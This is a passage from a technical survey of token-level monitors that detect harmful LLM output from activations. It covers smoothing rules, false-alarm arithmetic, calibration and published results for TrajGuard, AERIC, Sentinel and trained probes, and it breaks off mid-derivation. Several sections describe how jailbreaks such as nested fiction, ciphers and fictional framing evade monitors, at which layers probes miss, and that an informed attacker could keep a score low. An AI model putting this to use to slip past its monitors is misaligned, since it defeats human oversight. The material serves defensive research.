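If the lone 1 in the first stream comes from a harmless keyword and the other two streams come from harmful text, the maximum raises a false alarm on the first and misses the second. The persistence rule misses the third because every low score resets its count. Harmful text could easily produce a stream like the third, since words like "the" and "of" come between the words that carry the harmful meaning.

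### Fewer false alarms mean later alarms

With the EMA above, two scores of 1 in a row raise the average to 0.36 and trigger an alarm, so a harmless technical term that the tokenizer splits in two could be enough. With the threshold raised to 0.5, an alarm takes four such scores in a row. But the alarm for the steady 0.6 then comes at the ninth token instead of the fourth, and a passage that steadily scores 0.45 no longer triggers one.

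In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with a small language model they trained to classify each token of another model's response. Their rule stops the response after $k$ harmful tokens, whether or not these are consecutive. As they raised $k$, precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the detection rate) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Waiting for a few more tokens reduced recall only slightly because harmful responses in their dataset averaged about 416 words, roughly a third of them labelled harmful. A response with one dangerous sentence would contain far fewer harmful tokens for the monitor to count. Because the count never resets, a very long harmless response has more chances to reach $k$.

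### Isolated keywords

The tokens that cause false alarms are often specialist terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in probes that look for help with biological and chemical weapons. The probe scored every token, but each training conversation had a single label, harmful or harmless, so training needed a rule for combining the token scores into one prediction. Earlier probes used the maximum over windows of tokens, or a softmax weighting that also favours the highest-scoring windows. The paper argues that these rules make a probe more likely to rely on a few striking words.

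Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, during training, penalizes uneven scores within a harmless conversation. They tested it on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, mainly using a version of AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The results below are for conversations about biology with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| How training combined the windows | Low-false-positive AUROC |
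|---|---|
| Maximum | 56.5% |
| Softmax weighting | 65.4% |
| Average of the top eight | 78.8% |
| Average of the top eight, with the penalty | 82.2% |

He and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the full method improved the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. The comparison between softmax weighting and the top-eight average is the most informative, because the maximum-based probe also had a different architecture. In chemistry, the gain over softmax weighting on the same model was only 2.8 points, from 78.9% to 81.7%, with standard deviations of one to three points. On shorter conversations about other high-stakes subjects, simpler probes often did better.

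A harder test used 448 innocent prompts, including crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, built around 64 alarming terms. All the probes and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. Most probes also raised false alarms on questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players spread a disease. Averaging therefore reduces dependence on keywords but doesn't remove it, and it can't help much when a harmless conversation is full of alarming terms.

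The top-eight rule can also be met by a single high-scoring token, because its windows overlap and one such token raises 16 of them, enough to fill all eight places. The improvement may come more from how the rule changes training than from requiring high scores in separate passages. A difference-of-means score has no such training stage and can only be smoothed afterwards, so the more relevant result for it is that detection got steadily worse as He and colleagues raised the weight of their run-time EMA from 0.1 to 0.7. Like *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they applied this EMA to a sliding mean.

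### Evidence that disappears by the last token

A monitor could avoid aggregation by reading only the last token, since attention has already brought in information from earlier ones. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this approach on prompts. Doda trained probes on the last prompt token for three models, using plainly worded harmful requests and harmless ones, and then tested the probes on new harmful requests, the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, and XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

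| Share flagged by the last-token probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The missed jailbreaks often scored high earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 87 of the jailbreaks that the Llama probe missed. In all 87, the probe's score was above the threshold somewhere within the request and below it at the last token. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with an average of 0.174 at the last token. The other two models showed the same pattern.

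Taking the maximum over all prompt tokens recovered every missed jailbreak, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in a safe prompt averaged 0.998. Doda kept the threshold at 0.5, so a different threshold might work better, but averages that close to 1 leave little room for improvement. One likely reason for the high scores is that the probes were trained only on last tokens, so their training data didn't include ordinary words from the middle of a prompt. A developer who plans to score every token should therefore build the reference from every kind of token.

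Doda got much better results by modelling how the activations changed over the user's text. He reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states. One learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score for a prompt of $T$ tokens was the difference between their log-likelihoods, divided by length:

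$$\frac{1}{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\bigr]$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of reduced activations. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. It processes a complete prompt during prefill, so these results don't measure how well it would work on a partial answer during decoding.

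### How false alarms accumulate

Each token gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If a harmless token crosses the threshold with probability $p$, and tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A per-token false positive rate of 0.01% sounds very low, but over 1,000 independent tokens it gives

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

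If false alarms are independent across tokens, a per-token rate of 0.01% gives about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily produce. To keep false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token responses, the operator would need a per-token rate of about 0.001%.

Scores for neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, because their activations reflect much of the same text and smoothing reuses old scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies monitors that look for the token at which a model starts to make things up. The best monitor's scores had a correlation of 0.94 from one token to the next, and the correlation lasted for about 22 tokens.

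Correlation between tokens makes false alarms cluster. If harmless tokens cross the threshold in runs of 20, a per-token rate of 0.01% produces an average of 0.005 runs per 1,000 tokens, so about 0.5% of 1,000-token responses have a false alarm. Whatever the correlation, that share must lie between 0.01% and 10%, and independent tokens give a rate close to the upper limit. But clusters also tend to occur in text about particular subjects, so a microbiologist might trigger alarms constantly while most users never do.

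Correlation also makes persistence rules less useful. If tokens are independent and $p = 0.0001$, the probability of three false crossings in a row is $p^3$, or one in a trillion. If instead each crossing has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is $0.0001 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.000064$, only about a third lower than for a single crossing.

Operators can avoid modelling the correlation by setting the threshold on whole responses. In one of the methods that Schirmer and colleagues tested, the operator runs the monitor on $n$ harmless responses and counts how many, $F$, would trigger an alarm at any point. The operator then chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

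$$\frac{F+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable false positive rate per response. With 999 harmless responses and a limit of 1%, at most 9 may trigger an alarm. A limit of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 harmless responses with no alarms at all. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if future traffic resembles the calibration data.

That condition matters in practice. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified CUSUM to detect when a small model's mathematical reasoning has become repetitive or unproductive. To keep alarms on healthy solutions near 5%, the researchers needed a threshold of 11.4 on one set of problems and 47.7 on a harder one. Because scores changed with position, they compared each stretch of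 text with stretches at a similar position in other solutions. They set the threshold empirically, without a theoretical guarantee, because the stretches overlapped and were not independent.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

The first section's example showed false alarms outnumbering correct ones when harm is rare, and a more accurate monitor can have the same problem. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful responses with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million responses:

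- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of 10,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. With base rate $\pi$, detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would raise the share of correct alarms only slightly, to 1%.

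The same calculation shows how much published precision figures depend on the share of harmful responses in the test data. About 44% of the responses in the dataset of Li and colleagues were harmful. At that base rate, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.91 imply a false positive rate of roughly 1.5%. If only one response in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be about 0.006.

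### Measuring onset and delay

To measure how quickly a monitor reacts, evaluators need the onset, the first token at which a response becomes harmful. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset and the alarm:

$$\text{delay} = \tau - \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the onset and $\tau$ the alarm time. An alarm before the onset may be a false alarm or a successful prediction, so evaluators should report such cases separately.

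Average delay is easy to misread because it often includes only the cases the monitor detects. In Itkin's experiments, the fastest monitor raised its alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after the onset, but it caught only 24% of onsets. When he counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the averages for his monitors rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. For these results, he allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, which is generous for responses of about 120 tokens.

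Theory gives a lower limit on the delay. If an average of $\gamma$ harmless tokens must pass between false alarms, and each token after the onset supplies an average of $D$ units of evidence, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the data look before and after the onset. Itkin estimated it at 3.5, which gives a limit of 1.3 tokens for $\gamma = 100$. The formula assumes independent tokens and a large $\gamma$, so 1.3 is probably optimistic. CUSUM approaches the limit if it adds up exact log-likelihood ratios, but a similarity score is at best a rough substitute for them.

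Itkin also measured the benefits of a better score and of aggregation separately. Replacing a linear per-token classifier with a non-linear one shortened the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM shortened it by only another 4.5 tokens. His monitors used text statistics and output probabilities rather than activations, and were designed to detect invented facts, not harm. Still, the result suggests that developers should improve the score before refining the aggregation rule.

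The onset is also hard to label. In "To build a bomb, first you must", reviewers could reasonably disagree about which word makes the text harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model identify harmful sentences and then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. Kavumba and colleagues used a test set that marked only the first harmful sentence, and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. Their largest monitor was on time for 92.6% of 813 harmful responses, was late for 2.5% and raised no alarm for 4.9%. But in 91% of the examples, the marked sentence was the first in the response, and even an alarm at the first token counted as on time. As with *AERIC*'s early alarms, the monitor may have done little more than recognise harmful requests.

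Schirmer and colleagues avoid labelling where the harm starts by reporting how much of the response the model had produced when the alarm came. This measure is simpler but harder to interpret, because an alarm halfway through the response could come well after the harm starts or before it.

### What happens after an alarm

The best response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are wrong and how much damage a few more tokens could do.

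Logging records the alarm and lets generation continue, so it doesn't disrupt users. The records can reveal patterns across many conversations, but logging doesn't protect the person reading the current answer.

Pausing holds back further tokens while the system runs another check. Escalation passes the response to a slower, more accurate check, such as a guard model or a human reviewer, with or without a pause. In the base-rate example, escalation would send about 1% of responses to the second check. If that check also detects 90% of harmful responses with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it flags 81 harmful responses and about 100 harmless ones. The share of correct alarms rises from 0.9% to 45%, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. If both checks react to the same keywords, the improvement will be smaller.

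If an alarm stops the response immediately, the operator in the same example would cut off 111 harmless answers for every harmful one, which would be too many for most products. Stopping immediately makes more sense when the false positive rate is much lower or when the next tokens could trigger an irreversible action, such as a command from an agent. After stopping a response, the operator can replace it with a refusal, generate a new one or switch to a different model.

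Rolling back means removing recent tokens and continuing generation from an earlier point. The system must restore the text, the key-value cache and the monitor's own state to the same position, or later scores will reflect deleted tokens. The system can't retract text that the user has already read, so the operator must hold back some tokens before showing them. The section on latency discusses the resulting delay.

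Rolling generation back to an earlier point may not be enough, because the model can make the same mistake again. When Ettifouri and colleagues combined rollback with changes to how the model chose its next tokens, accuracy on 500 maths problems, each attempted three times, rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, while the model generated about 5% more tokens. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 54.0% with rollback alone and 55.2% without any intervention. The full method brought no improvement on a harder set of problems. These experiments concerned reasoning errors, but a model that has begun to answer a harmful request also still has that request in its context after a rollback. The operator would probably need to make another change, such as adding an instruction to refuse.

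## Similarity as a sign of harmful output

An alarm helps an operator only if a high score usually means the answer is harmful. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares each new activation with one set of examples from harmless requests and another from harmful requests. They tested it on jailbreaks and on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. They also measured how many false alarms the score produces without a further check.

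### How TrajGuard works

Liu and colleagues prepare the monitor once for each model:

1. Run 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions through the model and record the activations.
2. Reduce each activation to 64 numbers by keeping the directions in which activations vary most.
3. At each layer, compute the centre and covariance matrix of each set, adding a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix is safe to invert.
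4. Choose eight layers to monitor.

To choose the layers, they took activations from a separate set of jailbreaks and moved each one in random directions until it left the harmful region, which encloses 90% of the malicious examples. They kept the eight layers where the typical distance was shortest, arguing that these are the most sensitive to harm. But a jailbreak that already lies outside the harmful region gets a distance of zero, so the rule could also favour layers where jailbreaks hardly resemble harmful requests.

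While the model answers, the monitor repeats five steps for every token:

1. Average the activations of the latest three tokens at each chosen layer and reduce the result to 64 numbers.
2. Compute its Mahalanobis distance to the benign centre, $d^B$, and to the malicious centre, $d^M$, and take the difference $r = d^B - d^M$.
3. Average the differences over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. Call the result $\bar{r}_t$.
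4. Update a moving average that starts at zero: $p_t = 0.2\,\bar{r}_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}$.
5. If $p_t$ has reached the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause generation and ask a judge model.

A positive difference means the activation is closer to the malicious centre. An activation 9 units from the benign centre and 6 from the malicious one scores 3, while one 20 units from both scores 0. A monitor with only a benign reference would treat that last activation as an extreme outlier, so the second reference should reduce false alarms on text that is merely unusual. Unlike the corrected difference of means, the score doesn't reduce to a dot product with a single direction, because each set has its own covariance matrix.

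The smoothing delays the alarm. Suppose the difference jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, and the threshold is 0.5. An ordinary eight-token moving average first reaches the threshold at the eighth token after the jump, and the alarm comes at the tenth.

The judge is the same model that writes the answer, given a separate instruction to label the partial answer safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, generation stops. Otherwise, the system resets the moving average to zero, so that earlier values don't set off the same alarm again, and generation continues.

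### How well it stops jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues tested each of four models with 12 kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows the average attack success rate. For comparison, it includes Qwen3Guard, a guard model that checked only the prompt in this test.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard on the prompt | TrajGuard |
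|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The paper's main result, a 95% average defence rate, is the share of attacks that failed under TrajGuard. About 35% of the attacks failed with no defence, so TrajGuard stopped about 92% of those that would otherwise have worked.

TrajGuard compares less favourably with Qwen3Guard, a classifier that did not look at the answers but let through only 8% of attacks on average. Most of these jailbreaks were therefore recognisable before the model began to answer. TrajGuard's advantage was largest on DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fiction. Between 31% and 35% of those attacks got past Qwen3Guard, while 6% to 19% got past TrajGuard. For requests written in a cipher, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate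 from 29% to 14%. Liu and colleagues explain that a model has to decode such a request to answer it, so the harmful meaning appears in its activations.

On average, the monitor stopped seven of the 12 kinds of attack within 33 tokens, the fastest after 18, but it took 86 tokens to stop DeepInception. The experiments typically limited answers to 128 tokens, so a person reading a streamed answer could have received two-thirds of it before the monitor stopped a DeepInception attack. These figures count from the start of the answer rather than from the onset of harm, so they don't show how quickly the monitor detected harm once it began.

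In a further test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the average attack success rate was almost certainly 5%. The paper's text prints it as 0.05%, but its tables use fractions, in which 0.05 means 5%.

### What the score does without the judge

On Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on 250 XSTest prompts, which are safe but sound dangerous, and 200 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

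| Version | Added false positive rate, per response |
|---|---|
| Score alone, stopping at every alarm | 18.4% |
| Judge alone, checking every 40 tokens | 1.0% |
| Score followed by judge | 1.0% |

"Added" false positives exclude the harmless prompts that already counted as false positives with no defence. On XSTest, that baseline was 37%, presumably because Vicuna refuses many of these prompts by itself.

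The judge therefore cleared about 95% of the score's false alarms. Without the score, the judge did equally well on harmless text, so the benefit of using the score to determine when to run the judge was, in this test, to save computation. The section on latency gives the timings.

The ablation doesn't report attack success for the score alone, but the full results give an upper bound. The complete system can stop an answer only after the score raises an alarm, so the score alone must stop at least as many attacks. On Vicuna, its attack success rate is therefore at most 5%, with 18.4% more false positives. The score is a good first filter, but using it alone to cut off answers would be unacceptable in most products.

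All the prompts in both the Alpaca and XSTest sets were harmless, but how often the judge ran depended heavily on their subject. It ran 0.06 times per Alpaca query and 0.47 times per XSTest query. Even the lower rate is high for a monitor that acts alone. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 were harmful, such a monitor would raise about 600 false alarms for each correct one, even if it caught every harmful answer.

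A judge is still needed even with better smoothing. With the judge in place, requiring only one score above the threshold instead of three raised the added false positive rate on XSTest from 1.5% to 8.9%, because the extra alarms gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. Requiring five scores reduced the added false positive rate to 0.8% but doubled the attack success rate to 10%.

### Three hard cases

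An operator who concludes from a high score alone that an answer is harmful assumes that the reference captures harm itself, that a reference built from prompts also fits generated text, and that the threshold still works on new subjects. An operator who treats unflagged answers as safe also assumes that harmful answers rarely score low. Three constructed examples show where these assumptions could fail.

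| Constructed case | Harmful? | Why the score could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal that names a weapon and explains why the model won't help to build it | No | The request is harmful, and the answer repeats some of its words |
| A school chemistry lesson on why oxidisers make fires burn faster | No | The vocabulary overlaps with requests about explosives |
| Friendly advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor | Yes | The wording resembles ordinary support |

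No experiment covered here tests these exact answers, but several come close.

### Whether the reference captures harm

TrajGuard's malicious instructions differ from its benign ones in harmfulness, but probably also in subject, vocabulary and how likely the model is to refuse them. Any of these differences can move the two centres apart. The eightfold difference in judge calls between XSTest and Alpaca suggests that subject and vocabulary have a large effect.

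An example from Liu and colleagues illustrates the problem. A jailbreak asked Llama-2 for a story and told it to begin with a sentence announcing a tutorial on manipulating people. The alarm came after 16 tokens, when the model had written most of that sentence. Stopping there was sensible, since the tutorial would probably have followed. But the prompt had dictated every word so far, so the score can't have been a response to harmful instructions in the output.

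*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) provides a clearer warning about topic. Liu, He and colleagues trained small probes on the activation of the last prompt token, before the model starts to answer. They used 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images as harmful examples and 1,000 short, cheerful descriptions of life at home as harmless ones. They then combined several layers into a detector called Sentinel and tested it on other collections of prompts.

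On three collections of prompts related to image generation, Sentinel raised no false alarms at its default threshold and mostly caught between 76% and 99% of harmful prompts. On a fourth collection, Labelled, which included tweets and other ordinary text, its accuracy was about 84% on all six models. The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 84% of these texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have been just as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts. This may be because it had learned to separate cheerful domestic scenes from everything else.

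This also affects the paper's main finding, which Liu, He and colleagues call a recognition–enforcement gap. When they wrapped harmful prompts in role-play and similar framing, the models' refusals fell by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. They conclude that signals related to harm remain in the activations even when the model complies, but add that this doesn't mean the model understands malicious intent. The result is evidence that framing affects refusal more than it affects the middle layers. But a probe that mainly detects an unusual subject would also be stable, because role-play leaves the subject unchanged.

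Either explanation is a problem for a monitor of harmful output. If the score stays high whether the model refuses or complies, it detects harmful requests but can't distinguish a refusal that names a weapon from an answer that explains how to build one. Sentinel reads only the prompt, so the gap might narrow once the model has written part of its answer. TrajGuard's results don't settle this. Its call rates imply 0.29 judge calls per harmless query across both datasets, while the score alone wrongly stopped 18.4% of answers. Some answers may have set off several alarms, or some alarms may have occurred while Vicuna was already refusing, which would not count as added false positives.

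Developers can reduce these problems by choosing better examples. *AERIC* trains three linear scores on activations from one layer and combines them at every token:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The hazard score $f_t$ estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. The support score $c_t$ is high for safe, supportive or calming answers, and its training examples include harmless responses to harmful requests. Subtracting it lowers the total for such responses, which a topic-based score would flag. The residual score $r_t$ comes from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The monitor subtracts a summary of the prompt from the current activation and learns which remaining differences separate the two answers, so these differences can't be explained by the subject of the request. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the last two scores count,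 and a moving average smooths the result.

With Qwen3-8B, the three parts contributed as follows on the DiaSafety dialogues and on Harmful Advice, a collection of personal advice.

| Scores used | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| Hazard, support and residual | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The support score made by far the largest difference, raising AUROC on advice by almost 16 points. A monitor therefore benefits from examples of good answers to difficult questions as well as examples of harm. The matched pairs added only about 1.5 points on each dataset, which is less than the statistical uncertainty in either final figure (about three points on DiaSafety and slightly more on Harmful Advice).

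The hazard score is also meant to warn before harmful text appears, but the published tests give little evidence of how early it can do so. The tests of early alarms used harmful prompts, but the researchers didn't mark where each answer became harmful. They also instructed the models not to refuse, so the tests can't show whether the monitor would raise false alarms during refusals.

### Whether a prompt reference fits generated text

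Liu and colleagues built TrajGuard's references from instructions rather than answers because harmful answers were hard to collect. Many models refuse malicious questions, and the available answers are often incomplete. However, requests and answers are different kinds of text, and their activations could differ for that reason alone. For example, a user might ask "How do I make this?" and the model might reply "Heat the mixture slowly."

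A reference built from prompts can nevertheless help distinguish harmful answers, at least from ordinary harmless ones. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, activations were usually close to those of benign prompts. As the models answered, the average activation moved towards the malicious region, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The average for answers to benign prompts didn't move this way. These averages don't show how activations move during a harmless answer about weapons.

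Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a more basic problem with generated tokens. They collected about 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations for training, cut each answer to 500 tokens and sampled an activation every 25 tokens. At each of those points they compared two places where a monitor could read:

- the last token the model had generated;
- a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which they inserted into a copy of the conversation at that point.

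Linear classifiers using activations at the inserted marker reached more than 99.5% accuracy on separate test conversations. Classifiers using activations at the last generated token did substantially worse in every model family tested, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. In a two-dimensional plot for Llama-3.1-8B, activations at the last generated token became harder to separate as the answer got longer, while those at the marker became easier to separate.

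The marker is a better place to read the activation partly because it is always the same token. A generated token might be a comma, a number or half of a chemical name, and each changes the activation for reasons unrelated to harm. Zhang and colleagues add that safety training repeatedly teaches models to refuse immediately after this marker, which concentrates the relevant information there. As support, they let Gemma-2-9B continue from the marker after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1.3% without the marker.

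The USENIX experiments also show how much the reading position matters. Liu, He and colleagues measured how far a harmful prompt's last-token activation moved when they added a short phrase describing the content as fictional, artistic or harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine), averaged over all layers, was 0.09 with the phrase at the beginning and 0.47 with phrases of similar meaning at the end, where the monitor read a token from the added phrase. Both distances are probably too small, because the activations were not centred to remove the part they share. When the researchers instead averaged activations over the whole prompt, accuracy on one benchmark fell by about 60 percentage points, to 33%.

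TrajGuard's good results are compatible with these findings. It averages over several tokens and eight layers, which smooths out much of the variation between words, and its judge removes most of the remaining errors. A single cosine at one generated token is neither averaged nor checked by a judge.

A developer could combine the two approaches by inserting the marker about every 25 tokens and comparing its activation with references collected at the same marker. Zhang and colleagues used a trained classifier, but a simple difference of means might also work when the two groups are so well separated. The system would produce one score per check instead of one per token, and each check would require an extra pass through the model.

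This method also comes closest to handling the first two hard cases. With Gemma-2-9B, the marker classifier wrongly flagged 0.0% of answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.3% of answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 4, wrongly flagged 7.6% and 13.2%. These results show that science vocabulary doesn't have to cause false alarms, though exam questions are probably easier to classify than a lesson on oxidisers.

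Gemma-2-9B refused 14% of the XSTest prompts on its own, but the marker classifier flagged only 0.4% of the prompts, so it must have left nearly all the refusals unflagged. However, the XSTest requests were harmless. In the constructed case, the request for a weapon is still in the conversation before the refusal and could still raise the score.

### Whether the threshold carries over

A threshold can fail on new text in two ways. If all the scores shift by a similar amount, the operator can collect new examples and move the threshold. If harmless text scores as high as harmful text, no threshold will separate the two.

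For TrajGuard, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from benign validation text, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. In their ablation, the score alone had a false positive rate of 18.4% on the harmless test prompts. Part of the gap may arise because the 0.5% rate applies to individual scores, so false positives accumulate over a whole answer. Another part probably comes from the sensitive subjects in XSTest. The researchers warn that biomedical or legal use may require new references and periodic recalibration. This matters for the chemistry lesson, since a school or laboratory could produce such answers all day.

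*AERIC* gives a more direct comparison. For each model, the researchers chose a threshold on one dataset so that at most 10% of safe answers raised an alarm, then applied the same threshold to HarmBench requests.

| Model | Threshold | Harmful calibration answers flagged within 16 tokens | HarmBench answers flagged within 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.39 | 90% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.66 | 79% | 36% |

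The two models needed very different thresholds to meet the same limit on false positives. Detection fell by 31 and 43 percentage points on the new data. Nobody checked whether every HarmBench answer was harmful, so some of that drop may come from harmless answers that were correctly left unflagged. The test also included no answers known to be safe, so the false positive rate on the new data is unknown.

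Recalibration can't fix Sentinel's failure on the Labelled collection. When Liu, He and colleagues reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on that collection, Sentinel caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful texts, depending on the model. It didn't reliably rank harmful texts above harmless ones, and fixing that would require new training examples.

A threshold also has to keep working when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions for another 1,000 steps and left their marker classifier unchanged. The classifier still flagged more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens. After training on harmful answers, it flagged about 90%. The signal at the marker evidently persists through further training, but these figures cover only detection, and the same training could also have changed how often harmless answers set off an alarm.

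### Whether a low score means a safe answer

A low score is hardest to trust when harmful advice is blandly worded. *AERIC* tests a similar case by training its hazard score on openly harmful text and then applying the monitor to answers whose harm is implicit.

| Monitor | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| *AERIC* with Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.68 | 0.82 |
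| WildGuard-7B | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The three guard models below the first row classify text. ShieldGemma did worse than chance on Harmful Advice, so it tended to rank safe answers as more dangerous than harmful ones. Politely worded harm is evidently difficult for text classifiers too. Activations did modestly better than the best of them, though the margins of error overlap. But the AUROC on DiaSafety was only 0.71, so many harmful answers there must score no higher than ordinary safe ones. The advice to stop taking a medicine could easily be among them, particularly if its supportive tone also raised the support score.

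Some attacks succeeded against TrajGuard even though the score was high. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on cipher and DeepInception examples. On Vicuna, the success rate of DeepInception attacks fell from 16% to 0%. Since the judge runs only after an alarm, the score must have triggered an alarm for all the attacks that had previously succeeded, and the original judge must have cleared them. On Mistral, 10% of cipher attacks still succeeded, either because the score stayed low or because the new judge cleared them too.

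A low score can also depend on the choice of layer. Liu, He and colleagues found that probes in Qwen3-4B's early layers usually detected harmful prompts that began with a claim to be fictional, while probes in the final layers mostly missed them. Other changes to the prompt caused misses at other depths. This is a good reason to combine several layers, as Sentinel and TrajGuard do. Someone who knows how a monitor works may also be able to deliberately keep its score low, which is another reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety.

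An answer with a low score is more likely to be harmful if it comes from a conversation with a user who often elicits harmful answers. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, about 3 in 100,000 unflagged answers are harmful, but the rate among all answers was already only 10 in 100,000. If half the answers are harmful, as they might be for a user who repeatedly tries jailbreaks, about 23% of the unflagged ones are harmful.

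## Trained probes compared with a similarity score

If a similarity score flags harmless chemistry lessons, the developer can move the threshold or collect better examples for the reference. The developer can also train a probe, adjusting its weights to reduce its mistakes on labelled text. Google uses probes in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has run one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

### What training adds

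A difference-of-means direction stays the same even if it ranks many of the examples wrongly. A linear probe's weights also define a direction, but training adjusts them slightly after each mistake on a labelled example. It gives more weight to dimensions that help separate the two groups and less to noisy ones. Training also sets the bias, which determines how high a score must be to count as harmful.

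Training makes it easier to combine layers as well. The probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, which is equivalent to adding up one dot product per layer:

$$z_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w^{(\ell)} \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}$$

The result $z_t$ is a logit, and $\sigma(z_t)$ converts it into an estimated probability of harm. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, such a probe would have 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 weights. A developer could also add up one similarity score per layer, but would have to choose how much each layer counts, which a probe learns from the training data.

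### Harmful responses that begin harmlessly

Most safety datasets have only one label per response, which is a problem for a probe that has to score every token. Suppose two answers to the same question about cleaning products both begin "Some of these chemicals react with each other." One continues with advice on safe storage, the other with instructions for making a toxic gas. The activations for that first sentence are identical in both answers, but they are labeled safe in one and harmful in the other.

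For a label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a predicted probability $p$, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If a share $q$ of the responses with this opening are harmful, the average loss on the opening is lowest when the probe's predicted probability of harm, $p$, equals $q$. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the probe learns to give the opening a 50% probability of harm, even though the sentence itself is harmless.

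A difference-of-means direction suffers less from this problem. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the tokens in harmful responses are harmful, and the rest look just like tokens from harmless responses. Then

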